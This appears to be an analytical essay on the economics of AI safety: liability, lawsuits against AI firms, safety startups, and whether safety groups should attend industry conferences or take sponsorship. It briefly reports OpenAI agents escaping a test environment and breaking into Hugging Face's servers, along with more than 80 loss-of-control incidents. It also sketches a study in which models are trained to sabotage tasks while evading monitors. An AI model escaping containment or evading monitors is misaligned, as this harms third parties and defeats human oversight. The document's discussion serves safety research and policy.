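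The analogy holds best where the buyer suffers the loss. A company that lets hackers in may have to stop work, repair its systems, compensate customers and pay fines. Its customers suffer too, and security experts have long complained that companies underinvest because they don't bear all the harm. But the company bears enough of it to justify a large security budget. Because break-ins are common, buyers and insurers can also learn from other companies' experience which defences work.

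A catastrophic AI failure would mostly harm outsiders, and the company responsible could lose no more than it was worth. There would also be no series of earlier catastrophes to learn from.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face's servers and accessed five customer datasets. The attack was far from a catastrophe, but some of the direct damage fell on a company other than OpenAI. OpenAI's own research systems were also compromised, but it said its products, services and customer data were unaffected, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A developer that considered only the immediate damage to its own business would have had too little reason to prevent the attack.

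Share prices might not correct this, because investors care mainly about risks to the company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to warn investors, so this focus is not evidence that Anthropic ignores other people. But someone deciding whether to buy the shares could read a long account of the dangers and learn little about the ones that matter most to the public.

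Cybersecurity is a good precedent for products that stop leaks, fraud and faulty agents, but not for preventing catastrophe, unless the law makes companies liable for harm to third parties.

### Whether lawsuits and fines change companies

*Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* says that companies rarely act on safety for ethical reasons and respond instead to lawsuits, fines and nervous investors. Its main examples fit the claim. Around the start of 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok produced huge numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent. xAI first answered journalists with an automated insult, and restricted the image feature only after California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. Character.AI announced new safety features after families sued it over the deaths of teenagers.

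The order of events suggests that legal pressure made the companies act, but these cases also involved terrible publicity, which might have been enough. The essay's examples are also limited to incidents in which companies acted late. A company that quietly fixes a problem before anyone sues leaves no incident to write about, so these examples can't show how often companies act without legal pressure.

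The Hugging Face case is less clear because OpenAI announced new safeguards before it was sued. It disclosed the attack on 21 July, and in a report on 26 August it said it was isolating its tests better, tightening their internet access and adding monitoring. Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued on 16 November. OpenAI may well have expected a lawsuit, but embarrassment, pressure from Hugging Face or real alarm among its staff could also explain the safeguards. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson said that OpenAI had made an extensive effort to understand and fix the problem, and that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge.

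The possible fines range from trivial to serious, depending on how a court counts violations. California wants up to $2,500 for each violation of its unfair competition law by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it partly owns. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000. If it counted one per defendant for each of a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, and such a court order could matter more than the fines.

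Legal pressure may already have brought information to light. According to the complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also reports Bonta's figure of 80 known incidents. But a company that expects its records to end up in court also has a reason to write less down.

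Legal pressure does not necessarily help safety startups. A frontier developer such as OpenAI can respond by improving its own test environments and hiring its own staff. Lawsuits create customers for outside vendors mainly when the defendants are ordinary companies that use AI but lack the expertise to make it safe themselves.

### Where the two sides part

The largest disagreement is about whether work on today's products will help with much more capable AI. *The case for AGI safety products* says that nearly everything depends on this, and that anyone who thinks safety mainly needs theoretical breakthroughs should reject its argument. It presents monitoring as the most promising case but admits that nobody has yet verified this in practice. Researchers could test it by training models to sabotage their tasks while avoiding detection, then comparing how well commercial monitors and monitors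 designed to catch sabotage detect them. If the commercial monitors did nearly as well, and continued to do so as the models improved, the argument for safety products would be much stronger.

To study drift, someone would instead have to list the safety companies and non-profits founded in a given period, including those that failed, and record what their staff were working on several years later. Even this might not settle the question, because with 20 organisations in each group, a result in which half the companies and 30% of the non-profits had drifted could easily be due to chance. Interviews with founders who changed direction would help to show whether they did so because of investors, customers or their own doubts.

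On speed, supporters and critics mostly differ over how much unreliable AI holds developers back. Vendors could publish how many agents their customers ran, and how many serious incidents they had, before and after buying a safety product. A large increase in agents with no fall in total incidents would favour the critics. But it would be weak evidence of whether the extra sales had led developers to train more powerful models, which is the effect that worries critics most.

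The last disagreement is about what people at safety startups would otherwise be doing. Safety clearly gains when a founder builds even a modest safety product instead of sales software, but it probably loses when a researcher leaves a non-profit's work on deception to build the same software filter as five other companies. Funders and investors could learn a lot by asking founders and early employees what they would have done instead, ideally before offering them any money.

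## Whether safety groups should take part in industry conferences

Industry conferences are probably worth a safety group's time when it wants to learn something specific or reach particular people, but seldom otherwise. This is mostly a judgement, since nearly all the evidence comes from people who attended or organised events, and nobody seems to have measured whether a safety group's presence changes what companies build or buy.

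Whether to take part in a conference is a separate question from whether to raise money. A charity can speak at HumanX without selling anything, and startups can find investors elsewhere. Speaking is also much easier to reverse than taking investment, because a group that regrets a talk can stop going, whereas investors stay for years.

### Ways of taking part

The simplest option is to attend and speak. The AI Conference, a yearly event in San Francisco, listed Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, among its first confirmed speakers for 2026. An earlier edition advertised sponsor presentations alongside its expert sessions. Speakers at such events get a ready-made audience but can't choose who appears before or after them. Anthropic sells AI models, so Ameisen's appearance could promote the company as well as interpretability.

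A group that wants more control can hold its own event at or near the conference. In May 2024 the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, ran a roundtable inside the AI Expo for National Competitiveness in Washington. The institute's *IST Hosts Trust & Safety Roundtable at AI Expo* (2024) reports that the audience filled the room and that the dozen participants included people from Google, Microsoft, Samsung, a venture capital firm and several civil society groups. They discussed biased credit decisions, deepfake fraud and sexual images made without consent, which are all responsible AI topics. The account does not mention losing control of advanced systems. Such companies may only take part if that subject is left out, though it may also be missing because the roundtable was about consumer products.

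HumanX also lets outside organisations hold sessions through its "Partner Program". In 2026 one of these sessions was a members' meeting of InfraGard, which works with the FBI to protect infrastructure.

Hosting a dinner near the conference is cheaper still. Saphira AI, which sells safety-certification software, invited engineers, founders and researchers to its *Robotics & AI Safety Dinner @ GTC 2026* after a day at NVIDIA's conference. The advertised topics were mostly functional safety, including four industrial safety standards, but a frontier safety group could use the same format for the price of 20 meals.

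Safety groups could also protest outside the venue. This needs no ticket and may attract the press, but people are unlikely to explain their company's security problems to protesters. Protesting makes more sense for a group that wants companies to stop than for one that wants them to share information.

Safety groups can also run their own conferences. The Curve, held in Berkeley, is for people who expect AI to transform society but disagree about what to do. It began in 2024 with 220 people, according to Second Thoughts' *The Curve 2025* (2025). Golden Gate Institute for AI's 2026 event page, *The Curve*, describes a mix of "accelerationists and safety advocates", all invited by the organisers. A regular individual ticket cost $600, with discounts for people who couldn't afford it.

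The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) holds a more academic conference in Paris. The first took place at the OECD's headquarters on 6–7 February 2025, as ICT4Peace reported. The second took place at UNESCO House on 24–26 February 2026, according to Werner (2026), in *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI’26*, and more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* (2026).

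The drawback of a separate conference is that the people who buy AI may not come. *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference*, by the research firm Forrester, described enterprises as "conspicuously absent" from the first IASEAI conference, although academics, governments and leading AI vendors were there. The Curve seems to have the same gap. Of the 88 speakers on its 2026 page, ten worked for Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and others included two members of Congress, union leaders and the head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz. Nobody on the list came from a bank, a retailer, a manufacturer or any other corporate buyer, but the list was incomplete, and attendees who weren't speaking may have been different.

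### What a safety group could gain

Researchers who work on controlling untrustworthy models have to make assumptions about how companies use agents, such as which files an agent can open and who checks its work. At a trade show they can ask the people who made those decisions. HumanX, for example, held a roundtable on failing agents, a subject companies rarely publish anything about.

Safety researchers who recommend attending research conferences say that someone at a large poster session can read 600 titles, pick out 60 abstracts, and visit the 12 to 20 posters that still look relevant. They add that authors can often settle in seconds a doubt that the paper leaves open, and will talk about experiments that failed. Researchers outside the safety community also sometimes reach the same ideas independently, which is some evidence that those ideas hold up. Sceptics reply that many of the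 papers are poor or lag behind what the leading companies know, and that experienced researchers gain more from meeting people than from posters.

Only some of this applies to trade shows. Filtering by title works just as well, but HumanX's agenda has very little on frontier safety. Vendors' booth staff have good reason to keep quiet about failures, and no reviewer has checked the claims on their banners. Customers are likely to be more candid, particularly about products they regret buying. Few people at a trade show work on misalignment, so there is hardly any independent work to compare with. Meeting people, the sceptics' own reason for going to research conferences, applies best to trade shows.

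Trade shows also reach corporate buyers, whom safety events miss. Forrester argued that companies investing in AI have the most leverage to demand that it be safe and ethical. These buyers mostly want accuracy and security, but a safety group could give them a short list of questions for vendors, such as whether an outside organisation had tested a model for sabotage. If several large customers asked the same question, the developer would have a commercial reason to commission the test.

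Recruiting is a weaker reason to go. People who can do alignment research are much easier to find at NeurIPS or ICML. But trade shows might be better for hiring security engineers, operations staff or someone who knows insurance, and these people may never see a safety group's job advertisements.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a broader case for engaging with outsiders. It describes a small community that trains, funds and publishes its own researchers, many of whom live with and date one another. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, collected the reasons that researchers outside universities gave for avoiding the usual academic venues. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." The article concludes that the community's ideas get too little scrutiny and that outsiders have less reason to trust them. Taking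 part in a trade show might build a little trust, but it would add almost no scrutiny, because the people there have no particular expertise in judging whether an experiment on deception was sound.

### Time and credibility

Attending is expensive for a small organisation. Two full-price passes to HumanX would cost about $8,000. Four days of staff time per person, at $1,000 a day, would add $8,000, and travel at $1,500 each would add $3,000, for a total of about $19,000. The trip would easily be worth that if it led to one good hire, but probably not if it produced only 30 business cards. Free speaker passes would cut the total by about 40%, but the lost time may matter more than the money. A researcher who went to four such events a year would spend 16 days on them, or roughly 7% of the working year.

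People who expect dangerous AI within a few years will find that especially hard to accept. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the three months a fast research conference takes to publish a paper is a very long time in frontier AI. What safety groups learn about customers' current problems could become outdated just as quickly.

The other worry is safetywashing, in which an organiser points to a safety speaker as evidence that the industry takes safety seriously, even if the other 300 sessions ignore it. In their paper on corporate funding, Abdalla and Abdalla cite a conference that Google sponsored and planned in order to influence the debate on antitrust. The invitees included a "token Google critic, capable of giving some semblance of balance".

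Safety groups that criticise AI from the stage may still contribute to safetywashing. Transformer distinguishes safetywashing by AI companies from the tobacco industry's denials, because company leaders openly warn that their models could be catastrophic and then present themselves as the responsible people who must build them first. A general warning about catastrophe fits that message. It is harder for companies to co-opt specific criticism, such as a list of which companies at the event had let outsiders test their models and which had refused.

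The Partnership on AI shows how the problem can develop. Google, Facebook, Amazon and other companies founded it in 2016 to study good practice in AI, and many non-profits joined. One critic wrote that the non-profits had no power there and mainly gave the companies legitimacy. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020 because it had not seen the partnership change its corporate members' attitudes. According to VentureBeat's *What Big Tech and Big Tobacco research funding have in common*, the partnership's director, Terah Lyons, replied that changing large companies takes time. It does, but that makes slow change hard to distinguish from no change. A safety group that joins something similar would do well to decide beforehand what it expects to see within two years, and to leave if that doesn't happen.

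In *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, Parviainen describes a "virtue economy" in which large technology companies are the buyers and university ethics labs are the suppliers. A safety group that gives one unpaid talk is hardly a supplier in this sense, but the description fits better if the group also takes money from such a company.

### Corporate sponsors and the tobacco comparison

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) is the best-known criticism of industry funding. It asks readers to imagine a health policy conference on the harms of smoking where tobacco companies fund the event and many of its speakers, and argues that machine learning is in much the same position. The title refers to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry programme that recruited scientists to argue against rules on second-hand smoke.

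The literature on tobacco describes four purposes of funding academics: to look socially responsible, to influence universities' events and decisions, to steer researchers' questions, and to find sympathetic experts. Industry-sponsored symposia on second-hand smoke were skewed and of poorer quality than others. Imperial Tobacco withdrew its regular funding from a law conference at the University of Toronto after law students helped bring charges against a shop chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

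Abdalla and Abdalla counted sponsors and organisers at AI conferences. NeurIPS had at least two large technology companies in its highest sponsorship tier every year from 2015, and later more than five. All but one of its workshops on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent tie to such a company, and the exception featured heads of AI from big banks. FAccT had taken money from Google in all three years it had run, and from Microsoft and Facebook in two.

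They also looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto.

| Professors | Had direct funding from large technology companies | Had none | Unknown | Funded, as share of known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

The last figure attracted the most attention, and VentureBeat rounded it up to "nearly 60%". But it is the same as the figure for everyone working on AI, so it is not evidence that companies were singling out ethicists. Depending on how many of the 16 professors with unknown funding had company money, the true share of ethics researchers could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. Counting past jobs and student funding, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers whose history was known had some financial tie.

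These figures show how common the ties were, not what effect they had. Abdalla and Abdalla accept this and do not claim that companies intend to distort research. They point out that the proof against tobacco companies came from internal documents released in lawsuits. They also concede that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that an algorithm's harms are much harder to demonstrate than a death from smoking. They chose the tobacco comparison partly because it provokes a gut reaction. They found that without it, academics tended to become defensive and insist that peer review would prevent any bias. They reply that medical research also had peer review, and nobody in that field considered it a solution.

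Other researchers were divided over the paper. One conference rejected it as "conspiratorial", according to Williams (2021) in *The paper has been very divisive*, while some academics welcomed the analogy. Google replied in ITPro Today's *Silicon Valley pricing academics out AI research* that companies and universities should develop the science of AI together. David Harris, a former research manager at Meta, said in the same article that corporate labs may not censor results but may influence which projects people take on. Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist, said at NeurIPS 2020 that she would refuse Google's money. She thought that one person might keep funding and research separate, but that a whole group with the same funder would drift towards work that suits the funder.

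Harris and Abebe's version is more plausible than outright censorship, though it applies a little differently to frontier safety. Unlike tobacco companies, which wanted less research on the harms of smoking, some AI companies pay for research on the dangers of AI, so their money is more likely to shift attention between safety topics than to suppress the subject. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, for example, has called the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. His complaint about grantmakers suggests that a conference relying on one or two foundations instead of corporate money could have the same problem.

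### Who should pay for safety conferences

Separate conferences are expensive, which makes sponsorship tempting. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs EA Global (EAG), a series of conferences for people trying to do as much good as possible, many of whom work on AI safety. In *How much do EAGs cost and why*, Nathan (2023) put the cost at $1,500–2,500 per person per event, excluding staff salaries and other overheads. Attendees had been paying about $200, and donors covered most of the rest. At $2,000 per person, a conference the size of IASEAI's second one would cost $1.6 million.

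A reader of Nathan's post suggested moving some of the AI safety attendees to large, separate conferences, which the AI industry could subsidise. The reader acknowledged that this could be a "huge conflict of interest" but thought the savings might justify it. Daniel Eth liked the idea of safety conferences but called industry subsidies for them "a pretty bad idea". He argued that companies would be more willing to pay for other things, some of which, such as interpretability research, carried less risk of harm from the conflict of interest.

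Eth's ranking seems right. Other researchers can repeat an interpretability experiment and find out if it was wrong, but nobody can easily check which speakers an organiser decided not to invite. The conflict is also worse for some conferences than for others. A sponsor has far more reason to interfere with a panel on whether its next model should be legal than with a workshop on methods for reading a model's internal states.

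The Curve looks for sponsors and offers most of them a place in the programme. The Golden Gate Institute for AI has advertised the sponsorship packages, which it describes as flexible.

| Package | Price | Number available | Session included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $80,000 | 1 | Main stage, prime time |
| Gold | $40,000 | 3 | Second stage, prime time |
| Silver | $20,000 | 4 | Yes |
| Bronze | $8,000 | Unlimited | No |

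If The Curve sold all eight sponsorship packages that include a session, it would bring in $280,000. Ticket sales would bring in $210,000 if 350 people each paid $600, so sponsors could easily become the larger source of income. The packages may date from a different year than the ticket price, and a sponsor could be a foundation rather than a company. Still, The Curve has offered to sell sponsors time on stage, whereas HumanX keeps them off its stages.

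Fathom, a non-profit, takes no donations from corporations, including frontier AI companies, but two of its founders or executives were on The Curve's speaker list. An organisation can evidently turn down companies' money and still share a stage with them, which gives it most of the benefits of taking part without depending on their funding.

For research conferences, Mohamed Abdalla proposed to Williams that a central body should collect and distribute industry funding for elite universities. Acting alone is hard, he said, because whoever gives up the money first loses out. A similar pool could work for safety conferences, with companies paying into it without choosing the event, so organisers would have no sponsor to please. Companies that mainly want to display their logo at an event would presumably lose interest.

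### Evidence that attendance changes anything

Most of the evidence is praise. For Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve* (2025), the organisers asked a few of the 350 attendees at that year's conference for their thoughts. Sabrina Ross, a policy director at Meta, found that people who fear AI and people who are excited about it often start from the same facts and agree on many solutions, such as transparency. Jack Clark of Anthropic noticed that some alignment researchers and the hard right share concerns about AI and might form a coalition. However, the organisers chose whom to ask, and attendees who thought the conference was a waste of time would have been less likely to reply.

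The most useful testimony came from Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers. She heard dozens of ideas about student privacy and AI safety and hoped to include some in training for union members. This is more useful than a feeling that the conversations were good because researchers can check whether the training materials changed after the conference.

The Centre for Effective Altruism has better data than most organisers, but its data is still limited. It counts the connections people make, and has found that its virtual events produce about half as many per person as its in-person ones, for far less money. Its goal, however, is for people to move into more valuable careers. When a reader asked how its conferences compared with a careers advice charity in achieving this, the organiser replied that it had no particular measure of career changes per dollar spent.

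A proper test would need a comparison group, because people who seek out a safety group at a conference are probably more interested in safety already. If a group offered meetings to corporate buyers at several trade shows and more signed up than it could see, it could choose among them by lottery, then ask everyone six months later whether they had added any safety requirement to a contract with an AI vendor. If 5% of buyers would have done so anyway and a meeting raised that to 15%, the group would need about 140 buyers who got a meeting and 140 who didn't to have a good chance of detecting the difference. No small organisation meets that many buyers at one event, so several would have to pool their results.

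An invitation-only conference could do something similar by admitting a random half of the applicants who only just qualified. A year later, the organisers could compare how many people in each half had changed jobs, hired someone they met or started a joint project.

A safety group can list everyone it meets at a trade show and check after six months who is still in touch, who took a job and who changed what they buy. It could also spend the same number of staff days emailing similar people and compare the results. The two sets of contacts wouldn't be perfectly matched, but a large difference in the trade show's favor would be better evidence for attending again than any now available.
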